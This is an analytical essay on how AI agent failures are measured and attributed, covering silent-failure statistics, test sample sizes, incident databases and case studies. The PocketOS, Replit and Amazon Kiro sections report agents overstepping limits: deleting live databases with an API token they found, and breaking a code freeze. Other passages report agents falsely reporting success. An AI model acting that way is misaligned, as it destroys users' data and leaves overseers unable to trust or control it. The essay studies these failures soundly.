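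The fault had been fairly small until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it much worse. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. Its internal evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

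The 2026 bug that deleted the agent's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. The bug caused a form of context blindness, because the agent kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, having found that this made the agent slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It told users about the change in the product, so the change was hardly silent, but the company still needed complaints to learn that users disliked the result.

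In both years, user complaints prompted the investigations. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's traffic figures, but a company has little reason to invent embarrassing faults. More likely, there were other declines that nobody traced.

### Two separate claims about 78%

The claim that 78% of AI failures are invisible comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). The claim isn't about agents, and it is unrelated to the airline experiment, which coincidentally produced the same percentage.

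Potts and Sudhof studied ordinary English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats anonymously. After removing unsuitable conversations, Potts and Sudhof used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label the remaining 168,563. It classified 29,640 as failing to meet the user's goal. In 23,058 of these (78%), it found no overt sign from the user that anything was wrong, such as a correction or a complaint.

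"Invisible" therefore means that the user didn't object in the chat. A failure counts as invisible even if the user spotted the mistake and closed the window without replying. In 63.5% of the conversations in the initial sample, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 54.7%. Potts and Sudhof point out that this is still a majority, but it is a much less striking figure.

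The researchers adjusted the labelling against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each researcher then read 100 more with the model's analysis alongside, which made it easier to agree with the model than if they had labelled the conversations independently. Another version of the analysis, which used a different model as the judge, gave a similar overall figure of 79%.

The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is informative. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers generated the new answers themselves and no user was there to complain.

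Some retellings overstate the study's findings. TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?* describes failures that "leave no visible sign", but the study measured whether users showed that they had noticed a failure, which doesn't establish whether there were visible signs.

*78% of AI Agent Failures Are Invisible* (Kessler, 2026) applies the airline experiment's 78% to AI agents in general. Kessler writes that such failures leave "no log entry", but a log of the agent's tool calls would include the forbidden cancellation, without an error beside it. Kessler also credits the experiment to Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but an independent researcher and two others from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur and MIT wrote the paper on it.

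Kessler then estimates that a business session with eight tool calls would contain about 4.4 silent errors. This calculation uses 70.4%, the share of whole tasks that failed, as if it were the chance that any one call was wrong. Kessler acknowledges near the end of the article that the 78% is specific to one model and one benchmark.

### Checking the result instead of the report

The most direct way to catch a false report of success is to look at what the agent changed. For example, after an agent reports moving a dentist's appointment, a simple program can check that the calendar contains exactly one such appointment, on the date the practice confirmed.

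Checking before the change takes effect is better still. Reddy and colleagues added four small programs that compared each proposed change with the airline's rules and current records, and blocked it if it broke a rule. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

Almost all of the improvement with gpt-4o-mini came from the program that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. The researchers audited their checks and found that this one had blocked 161 changes, all correctly. The baggage check had blocked 42 changes, 40 of which were legitimate. A company that adds such checks therefore needs to test them too.

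The check also has to test the outcome that matters. Lovable's scanner checked only that a rule existed, while Palmer's script tested whether the rule worked by trying to read the data as a stranger would. Neither approach helps when success is a matter of judgement, such as whether an agent chose a convenient time for the appointment.

### How many test runs it takes to notice a decline

A company can detect a gradual decline by running the same set of tasks before and after every change, and at regular intervals in between. Agents don't give the same result every time, which makes a decline harder to detect.

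Suppose an update lowers an agent's task completion rate from 95% to 92%. Its failures have risen by 60%, from 5 to 8 in every 100 tasks. But if the company runs only 100 tests, the agent would score 92 or lower about 13% of the time by chance even without the update, and the updated agent would still score 95 or higher about 18% of the time.

A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of runs needed for each version is then roughly:

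n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,055

The value 1.96 comes from the chosen risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the chosen chance of detection. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by luck. The company would need about 1,055 runs each of the old and new versions. If it already knew the old success rate precisely from earlier testing, about 480 runs of the new version would be enough.

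A decline of this size is realistic. After the April 2026 prompt change, one evaluation in Anthropic's broader set showed a 3% drop that the narrower set used before release had missed.

Faults that affect only some requests are much harder to find. Suppose Anthropic's routing fault had cut the success rate from 95% to 45% on the requests it affected. With 0.8% of traffic affected, overall success would have fallen only to 94.6%, and detecting the drop would have taken about 48,000 runs per version. With 16% affected, overall success would have fallen to 87%, and about 200 runs per version would have been enough. The tests would also have to go through the same servers as customers' requests, because a test on a separate machine would miss the routing fault. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

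The formula assumes that every run is independent, so repeating a few tasks many times isn't as good as testing many different ones. Reddy and colleagues compared 250 runs with their checks to 250 without, and estimated that the benefit was between 4.0 and 21.2 percentage points. They then did three times as many runs of the same 50 tasks, and the range was almost the same, at 4.1 to 21.3. The extra runs couldn't show how the checks would perform on other tasks.

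### Sampling finished jobs for human review

Fixed tests cover only the kinds of task someone thought to include. A company can find other failures by having people review a random sample of real jobs. If 1% of jobs fail silently, a reviewer who checks 100 jobs has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and one who checks 300 has about a 95% chance. These figures assume the reviewer recognises every failure, which requires checking the calendar or database as well as the agent's report.

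Such reviews can be slow. Potts and Sudhof found that thoroughly checking a single conversation could take extensive research, for example when the user had asked for help with complex code. Automated monitoring is faster, but Partnership on AI warns that it can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. Reviewing only the jobs that customers complain about would cost less than either, but would miss failures that no customer noticed.

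## Do most failures come from infrastructure or from the model?

When an agent books the wrong appointment, a reviewer still has to work out whether the calendar data was stale or the model misread it. Many articles for people who build agents attribute most failures to infrastructure, meaning anything other than the model, such as permissions, tools, data feeds, the harness or missing safeguards. Some give a percentage, but readers seldom learn what the author counted.

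### Where the percentages come from

The figure of 88% comes from one developer's spreadsheet. In *88% of AI Agent Failures Have Nothing to Do With the Model*, Panchyshyn describes reading the full traces of a few hundred failures in a production system and noting the cause of each. In about 38% of them the agent couldn't see the data it needed, and in 22% it had the right source but retrieved the wrong document. Another 18% came from giving one agent too many jobs, 10% from unclear instructions and 8% from poor handling of memory. The model made a logical error in 12%.

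These shares add up to 108%, and the five causes other than the model add up to 96%. The 88% figure is 100% minus the model's 12%. The error has little effect, since scaling the shares to total 100% leaves the model with 11%. The choice of labels matters more. One example in the "too many jobs" group is an agent with 40 tools that looks up a customer's record when it needs the order system. Fewer tools would help, but the model still picked the wrong one. Counting every failure in that group as a model error would raise the model's share to about 28%.

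Panchyshyn did read traces, which many people who publish such figures don't claim to have done. But Panchyshyn doesn't mention a second coder, and the article covers one person's experience with one system.

The claim that 65% of enterprise agent failures trace to "context drift" is unclear because two articles define the term differently. Semenenko (2026), in *21 ways AI agents fail in production*, uses it for data that changed after the agent captured it, as when an agent queries a database column that somebody renamed six weeks earlier. Kim, in *65% of Enterprise AI Failures Trace Back to Context Drift*, means that the context window fills up with old conversation and the agent loses track of its task. An agent can have one problem without the other, so the articles can't both be right about what the 65% measures.

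kshirol-dev's *The Adoption Gap* has almost the same sentence as Kim's article, and neither names a study behind the number. According to memU's *What Is AI Context Drift?*, "context drift" is an informal term and no study gives a single failure rate for it. memU sells memory software for agents and would benefit from a high one, so its denial is fairly credible.

Semenenko's article also gives an unrelated figure of 88%, for the share of agent projects that supposedly never reach production. A reader of both articles could easily think they confirm each other.

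The company ChatSee.ai has a much larger sample. Dana Ellison reports in Forkast that ChatSee analysed more than 10,000 enterprise AI failures from 2023 to 2026 and attributed fewer than 10% to hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. A model can also ignore an instruction, choose the wrong tool or stop too early, none of which is a hallucination in the usual sense, so we can't assume that infrastructure caused the rest.

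Delafosse's *82 Of Ai Bugs Come From Hallucinations* reports the opposite pattern. It attributes 82% of serious AI bugs to hallucinations and other inaccuracies, but calls the number a "composite insight" drawn from incident reviews, support data and public research. The article also carries a notice that a company called CoreProse generated it in two minutes and six seconds. It defines an AI bug as a defect in which incorrect model output causes harm, and it discounts "infra noise" before calculating the share, so a high share for the model was almost guaranteed.

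Digital Applied's *AI Incidents H1 2026 Retrospective* (2026) covers more than 50 public incidents. It groups infrastructure failures with outages at model providers and breakdowns in human review, in a leftover category of about 10%. The five main categories should make up the other 90%, but their shares add up to 100% (35% hallucination, 25% tool misuse, 15% prompt injection, 13% bias and 12% data leakage). The report's stated period is January to June, but the company published it on 15 May.

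Infrastructure's small share again depends on how failures are labelled. "Tool misuse" includes server outages that agents made worse by retrying, and "data leakage" includes searches that crossed a permission boundary. Panchyshyn would probably have counted many of these as infrastructure failures. Counting both categories as infrastructure would raise its share from about a tenth to more than 40%.

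Most of these authors have something to sell. Semenenko's company rebuilds failing AI systems, Kim's article promotes a product that stores agents' shared state, Delafosse's advertises CoreProse's cited articles, and Digital Applied offers incident-response programmes. MongoDB sells databases, and its *Why Every AI Workflow Is Really a Data Problem in Disguise* approvingly quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, as saying that most agent failures are now "context failures". Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) calls such deletions tool failures, and it appeared on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools.

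Sometimes companies can't identify a cause. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers, in which 16% of the rollbacks happened because the company couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong. None of the percentages above includes a category for "unknown".

### Four claims in one sentence

"Infrastructure caused the failure" can mean at least four things.

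| Meaning | Example | Did the model also make an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A component other than the model broke | The calendar service returned last week's entries as if they were current, and the model couldn't have known | No |
| A missing safeguard let a model error do damage | The model chose to delete the whole calendar, and nothing asked the user to confirm | Yes |
| Engineers made the repair outside the model | After the agent booked a day when the practice was closed, the developer added a check on opening days | Possibly |
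| The whole system is to blame | Nobody had tested the agent, its permissions were too wide, and it misread the dentist's reply | Possibly, since the model is part of the system |

Only a broken component rules out a model error, but people often use evidence for any of the other three to support the claim that models are rarely at fault.

Arthur, in *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, makes the fullest argument for the infrastructure view, using nine incidents from December 2023 to April 2026. Two of them are good examples of component failures that no improvement to a model would have prevented. In May 2025 LangSmith, a service for monitoring agents, went down for 28 minutes because a security certificate had expired. In February 2026 an update to n8n, software for automating work, made it describe its tools in a format that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems rejected.

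However, neither case involved an agent doing something harmful. Of the nine cases, only the deletions at Replit and PocketOS did. Three others are about chatbots, one is about Google's search summaries, and one is about how much text a model can reliably handle.

Arthur writes that the agent in the Replit case had write access to the live database, and that this "is the entire incident". The deletion did require that access. But Jason Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and an agent that obeyed it would have deleted nothing, even with the same access. Arthur's other main argument is that each of the nine cases had a fix that didn't require a better model. This may be true, but it doesn't show what caused the failures, which is the subject of the article's title.

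It can also be hard to tell a broken component from a model error. In *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak describes an agent that checks a company's software for vulnerable packages. A network fault garbles a database reply, and the agent treats it as valid and files tickets about vulnerabilities that don't exist. Pathak concludes that the model performed correctly and that the surrounding software should have caught the bad data. Such a check would be a good idea, but a more careful model might have noticed that the reply made no sense. The example is a composite of several deployments, so there is no trace to settle the question.

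Even what counts as "the model" is unclear. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. The model itself hadn't changed, but a customer could reasonably have said it had got worse.

### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a good case for comparing these meanings because the company's founder and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts.

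PocketOS's customers are mainly car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to 24 April and lists Crane, the founder, as the deployer. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

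To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system accepted without asking for confirmation, and this deleted the volume with the live database along with the volume's backups.

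The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

It did recover the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. The OECD record doesn't mention it, so a reader would think that PocketOS had lost everything permanently. The record's "30-hour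 outage" probably comes from Crane's post, which says he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were already working again, with gaps in their data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can limit a token's access. Crane complains that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that PocketOS had one with the widest access. He admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both descriptions may be partly right. A customer could limit a token to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't list any token limited to one kind of operation. Crane thought his was limited to managing domains.

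Railway had documented that deletions through its API were permanent. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's database, lost around 13 April, an employee explains that the company's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its website. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the period now also covered deletions through the API, and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason.

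The agent's reason for deleting the volume is much less clear. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, like the Replit agent's, may not describe what led to the action. The blogger genxjamerican (2026) points out in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that Crane never explains what the routine task was, or why mismatched credentials led to a deletion instead of an error message.

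The agent also quoted a rule it had broken, which banned destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the deletion went against the rule's intent but not its wording. Arthur suggests that Cursor had weakened the safety rules by summarising them. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a summary, and the agent could still quote the rule when Crane questioned it, so this explanation seems doubtful without a trace of the agent's run to support it.

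These accounts differ widely on what was to blame. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and said he would write about the model's responsibility later. The OECD record attributes the event to the agent's "autonomous decision". Arthur writes that none of the underlying failures were model failures.

### What would have prevented it

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test to decide whether something caused a harm. They ask whether the harm would have happened without it. By this test, the PocketOS incident had several causes.

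| Change | Probable effect | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway's system would have refused the deletion | Railway, by offering one |
| A token that worked only in staging | Railway's system would have refused to delete the live volume | PocketOS |
| No token in any file the agent could read | The agent might have stopped, or might have found another way | PocketOS |
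| Confirmation by a person outside the agent's control | Someone at PocketOS could have refused | Railway |
| A 48-hour recovery period | The agent would still have deleted the volume, but PocketOS could have restored it quickly | Railway |
| A block on destructive commands in the programming tool | The command would not have reached Railway | Cursor |
| A model that stopped at the mismatch and asked | There would have been no command to block | Anthropic |

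Narrower credentials could have prevented the deletion, depending on how they were restricted. A token limited to the live environment, where a company would normally manage its customers' domains, might still have been able to delete the live volume. A model that stopped and asked would also have prevented the deletion, whatever the token allowed. The permissions were therefore a cause, as Arthur says, but Arthur is wrong to conclude that the model wasn't one too.

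For the same reason, two percentages that seem to contradict each other can both be true. Suppose an investigator has full traces for 100 failures and tests each one twice, first with better permissions and then with a better model.

| | A better model would have prevented it | A better model would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better permissions would have prevented it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Better permissions would not | 10 | 10 | 20 |
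| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 failures, better access controls would have prevented 80 and a more capable model would have prevented 70. A company that sells access controls can truthfully report that infrastructure caused 80% of the failures, and a company that sells a more capable model can truthfully report that the model caused 70%. Both companies count the same 60 failures, which either change alone would have prevented.

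If each failure could have only one label, the result would again depend on how the 60 were assigned. Assigning them all to infrastructure gives 80% infrastructure, 10% model and 10% other. Assigning them all to the model gives 20%, 70% and 10%, and splitting them equally gives 50%, 40% and 10%.

The but-for test can miss causes. If two safeguards are missing and both are needed to stop a failure, adding either one alone changes nothing, so under the test neither absence is a cause. Some of the 10 failures in the bottom right of the table could be of this kind. An investigator would have to try the changes together to find out.

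### Amazon's outage, and what a repair reveals

Amazon's account of an outage in December 2025 is an example of a company choosing one cause from several. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete the environment and rebuild it, and a service customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China.

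Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. The engineer involved had wider permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon may be right about the permissions, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower ones. But if the newspaper's sources are right, a less drastic choice by the agent would also have avoided the outage. A person with the same access could have made the same mistake, but that shows only that the permissions were dangerous. Investigators wouldn't normally clear a person who deleted a live system just because the system allowed it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so "user error" was the more convenient explanation, although the user was one of its own engineers.

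The new review requirement doesn't settle the question either. Most companies that deploy agents can change permissions in an afternoon but can't retrain the model, so they will repair things outside the model whether or not the model made a mistake, just as Replit separated its databases after the agent broke the freeze. Researchers who infer causes from repairs will therefore classify nearly every failure as an infrastructure failure.

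Improvements to models are also harder to connect with particular incidents than infrastructure fixes are. A developer may train its next model to ask before deleting things, partly because of cases such as PocketOS, but the new model will arrive months later with hundreds of other changes. Railway added a recovery period the week of the incident, so the incident record will include it.

Panchyshyn's argument from repairs is better because it compares their effects. Moving a production agent to the next generation of model typically raised its accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, while fixing retrieval, narrowing the agent's job and building proper tests raised it by 15 to 25. If these numbers are right, that team should work on retrieval first. But they come from one developer's experience, without details of the models or tests. They also depend on where the team started, since a team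 with excellent retrieval and an old model might see the reverse.

### Changing the model and keeping the tasks

A more reliable way to separate the causes is to change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same, as Chen did with the compaction summaries. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, a study of 310 traces from ITBench, a set of tests in which agents investigate simulated faults in a company's computer systems. The agents used the same kind of harness, built with OpenAI's Codex, but ran on three different models.

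The researchers labelled each trace using MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Its creators developed it from more than 1,600 traces of agents built with seven different frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- system design issues, such as repeating steps, losing the conversation history or not recognising when to stop;
- misalignment between agents, or between an agent and its surroundings, such as failing to ask for clarification or wandering off the task;
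- verification problems, such as stopping too early or wrongly confirming that the job is done.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall (roughly, how much of the right answer the agent found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces in which the agent lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

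The models also failed in different ways. Gemini-3-Flash tended to find the right signals and then finish without checking them. Wrong verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Kimi-K2 often stopped just before solving the problem or carried on indefinitely. In 92% of its failures, it did something that didn't match its own reasoning, such as working out the right next step and then running an irrelevant command. GPT-OSS-120B tended to make a small mistake early and build on it until it lost track of the original task.

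Since the harness was similar for all three, the model must account for much of the difference. This is strong evidence against Semenenko's advice that the fix is "never" a better model. Sebin and colleagues also found that the strongest of the three had fewer problems per failure and was easier to diagnose, whereas Semenenko warns that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch.

MAST classes the loss of conversation history as a system design issue, so a researcher who counted failures by MAST group would attribute it to the system. But it happened in about a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of Gemini's. The weaker model may have taken more steps and filled its context window, or it may have made worse use of the history it had. Either way, the failure depended on how the model and the harness worked together, and assigning it to one of them would be misleading.

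The researchers changed the model but not the harness, so the study can't show how much a better harness would have helped each model. The article gives no figure for agreement between the people or programs that labelled the traces. It also lists wrong verification as one of the clearest "fatal" failures and later as one from which agents can recover. The three models differed greatly in quality, so a company choosing between two leading models would probably see a smaller gap.

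Most of the repairs that Sebin and colleagues recommend are outside the model. They suggest that agents running on Gemini should have to produce evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before finishing, and that separate software should decide when Kimi-K2 stops. In earlier work with MAST, rewriting instructions improved performance by up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding an agent to summarise progress, improved it by up to 53%. The study by Sebin and colleagues therefore supports both sides, because the failures varied greatly with the model but the most practical repairs were to the harness.

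A company can run a smaller version of this comparison itself. Panchyshyn recommends keeping 50 to 100 questions for which the team knows both the correct answer and the document that contains it. If the agent answers incorrectly and didn't retrieve the document, the problem is in retrieval. If it retrieved the document and still answered incorrectly, the problem is in the model or its instructions. If it answered correctly without retrieving the document, it was probably lucky, and Panchyshyn would still fix the retrieval.

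### The case for safeguards, and who has to act

The best argument for the infrastructure view is that a safeguard outside the model works whatever the model does, and this holds wherever most failures come from. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month with access to a live database, and the model wrongly tries to delete the database once in every 50,000 tasks, or twice a month. A model ten times as reliable would still delete it about once every five months, whereas an access token without permission to delete would prevent every deletion.

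Such a safeguard also protects the company from tired employees, faulty scripts and attackers. It keeps working when the company changes models, and an engineer can test it with a single command. An instruction in a system prompt has none of these advantages, because it works only if the model follows it. Crane says that in his own case, PocketOS had written safety rules and they didn't stop the agent.

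Safeguards work best when engineers can specify the forbidden action in advance, and are much less useful when an agent misuses a permission it needs for its job. TinyFish's *The Agent's Alibi* mentions a customer-service agent that ordered a replacement credit card before the customer had agreed to one. The agent needed permission to order cards, and every step in its log looked normal. A confirmation button would have helped, but a company can't put one before every step without losing most of the benefit of using an agent. Preventing the remaining errors requires a model that can tell whether the customer has agreed.

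TinyFish's main objection is that blaming the system can leave nobody obliged to change. For decades, plane crash investigators wrote "pilot error", which didn't identify what to fix. They later improved on this by looking at the whole organisation. But if every failure is attributed to the system, the maker of each part can blame the others. TinyFish argues that shifting blame is even easier with agents, because an error at the third step may not show until the seventeenth and is then hard to trace.

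This objection is fair, but it applies mainly to the vague claim that the whole system is to blame. An investigator can avoid it by listing each change that would have prevented the failure and who could have made it, as in the table for PocketOS. Railway has made one of those changes and promised to reconsider how it presents its tokens. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports any change by Cursor, whose tool sent the command, or by Anthropic, whose model chose to delete the volume.

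## Why counts of public reports do not give failure rates

Arguments about whether models or infrastructure cause most failures rely on recorded failures. Even if investigators agreed on the cause of every recorded failure, their percentages could still be wrong for agents in general. A failure enters a database only if someone notices it, thinks it worth mentioning and makes it public, and an editor then finds and accepts it. Some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to get through these steps.

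### From failures to records

Suppose that in one year agents fail in only two ways. In 90,000 cases they do the work wrongly without triggering an alarm, and in 10,000 cases they delete something. Users notice 80% of the deletions and publicly report one in eight of those. Editors find half of the reports, so a deletion has a 5% chance of being recorded. Users notice only 4% of the silent failures and publicly report one in twenty of those. Editors again find half of the reports, so a silent failure has a 0.1% chance of being recorded.

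| | Failures | Chance of a record | Records | Share of failures | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 90% | 15% |
| Deletions | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 10% | 85% |

Deletions are a tenth of the failures but 85% of the database. In general, if f is the number of failures of one kind and r is the chance that such a failure becomes a record:

share of records = (f × r) ÷ (the sum of f × r over all kinds)

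For deletions, this is 500 ÷ (500 + 90), or about 85%. The share of records equals the share of failures only if every kind of failure is equally likely to be recorded.

Collecting more records in the same way would not correct the estimate. Deletions would still make up 85% of a database ten times as large, and the larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong figure.

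If researchers knew how much more likely deletions were than other failures to become records, they could correct for it. In this example the factor is 50, and dividing the ratio in the database (500 to 90) by 50 gives the true ratio of one to nine. In practice this factor is usually a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. From the same database, a researcher would estimate that deletions made up 36% of failures if the factor were 10, but 3% if it were 200.

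The chance that a failure is recorded can also change from year to year. Suppose a popular harness adds an alarm that makes silent failures ten times as likely to become records. The next year agents fail as often as before, but the database receives 900 silent failures instead of 90, and deletions drop to 36% of the total. A journalist could report a tenfold rise in silent failures when people were only noticing more of them.

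Even a correct share is not a failure rate. Calculating a rate also requires the exposure, which is the amount of agent use in which a failure could have happened. If the 10,000 deletions came from 100 million runs, the rate is one deletion in 10,000 runs. If they came from a million runs, it is one in 100. The database contains 500 deletions in both cases. Zhang and colleagues could calculate their rate of 19.2% because they knew how many controlled tests they had run. Collections of press reports don't include the total number of runs, because newspapers don't cover routine tasks that agents complete correctly.

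### Harm in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 184 of their registry's 487 records, or 38%. That percentage mostly depends on how the recorded failures became known, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
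| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

The low shares in the last two rows are expected, because researchers who disclose a vulnerability responsibly want it fixed before anyone exploits it. If researchers had published twice as many of these findings, with the same small share involving harm, the overall figure would have fallen from 38% to 24% without any agent behaving differently.

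The 95% for safety failures isn't a rate either. A user has much less reason to report an agent that starts to delete a database and then stops than one that deletes it, so the registry probably lacks most of the harmless cases.

For claims about what agents do, Kumar and colleagues mainly use 336 records in which the system was generative AI and the agent itself acted. Harm actually occurred in 24% of these, but that share changes a good deal depending on which records are included.

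| Records included | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main population | 81 of 336 | 24% |
| Main population, high-confidence records only | 70 of 314 | 22% |
| Main population plus systems without generative AI | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| Main population plus generative systems that did not act themselves | 140 of 441 | 32% |
| Main population without the largest source website | 81 of 261 | 31% |
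| Main population without the ten largest source websites | 67 of 166 | 40% |

Kumar and colleagues give two ranges around the 24% (81 of 336 records). The narrower one, 20–29%, is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of how far a percentage could plausibly be off by chance. It assumes that each record is an independent draw, like a randomly chosen voter in a poll.

But the records aren't independent. The largest source, a security-research site called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, so those 75 shouldn't be counted as separate observations. None of them involved realized harm.

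The wider range, 15–38%, allows for some of this. Kumar and colleagues grouped the records by the website of their first source. A program then made 10,000 random draws of whole websites, allowing repeats, so Embrace The Red might appear twice in one draw and not at all in the next. The range describes how widely the share of records with realized harm varied across the draws. It is about as wide as the Wilson interval for 50 independent records, so the 336 records estimate this share roughly as precisely as 50 independent ones would. Even 50 may be too high, since one research team or criminal campaign can account for records on several websites.

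The ten largest websites supplied 170 of the 336 records, and only 14 of those 170 involved realized harm. Removing the 170 raises the share of records with realized harm to 40%, which is outside even the wider range. Leaving out the registry's most productive researchers just produces a different selection of reports, so the 40% isn't a better estimate, and Kumar and colleagues don't present it as one.

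Neither range accounts for failures that nobody published. Similarly, a pollster who surveyed only people who had written to a newspaper could calculate an interval, but it would not show what everyone else thought.

### Autonomy and harm

In the registry's main population, realized harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, 8% of those about agents that needed approval for consequential steps, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. These are shares of records, so they do not show that giving an agent more autonomy makes it several times more dangerous.

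Kumar and colleagues published the counts behind these percentages, so readers can check them. The table below groups attacks in the wild and safety failures as "field records", and vulnerabilities and demonstrations as "research records".

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share that are field records | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
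| Share with realized harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Harm among field records | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm among research records | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records that involve harm closely follows the share that come from the field. Among field records alone, harm was nearly as common for assistants (86%) as for fully autonomous agents (91%). Assistants have a low overall share of records with harm because 76 of their 83 records came from researchers looking for weaknesses.

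One way to adjust for this is to give every group the same mix of records as the main population, which is 28% field records and 72% research records. Assistants would then have a share of 0.28 × 86% + 0.72 × 1.3%, or about 25%, and fully autonomous agents would have 0.28 × 91% + 0.72 × 7.7%, or about 31%. This shrinks the gap from 46 percentage points to 6. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, because a different outcome in one of the assistants' seven field records would move their share by 4 points.

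Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the full catalogue, using all four classes separately. The shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in order of increasing autonomy. They warn against relying on these numbers because some cells contain only one or two records.

Autonomy may make a difference even if the adjusted figures show none. If autonomous agents do cause more harm, more of them will turn up in field records, and an adjustment that evens out the field records will remove part of the effect it was meant to reveal. The adjusted comparison may therefore hide the effect of autonomy, though the unadjusted one may exaggerate it.

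Comparing the failure rates of autonomous agents and assistants would require knowing how many tasks each kind carried out, but the registry does not record how much either was used. The tasks should preferably be similar too, because people may give autonomous agents access to live systems that they would never give an assistant, and that access could explain any difference in harm.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

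The overlap between two databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed, using capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Wang and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), with only six incidents in both. They used this small overlap as a reason to search both repositories, but did not estimate a total from it.

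The AIID had six of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also had 30% of all the incidents that could have qualified, its 16 entries would imply a total of about 53:

total ≈ 20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

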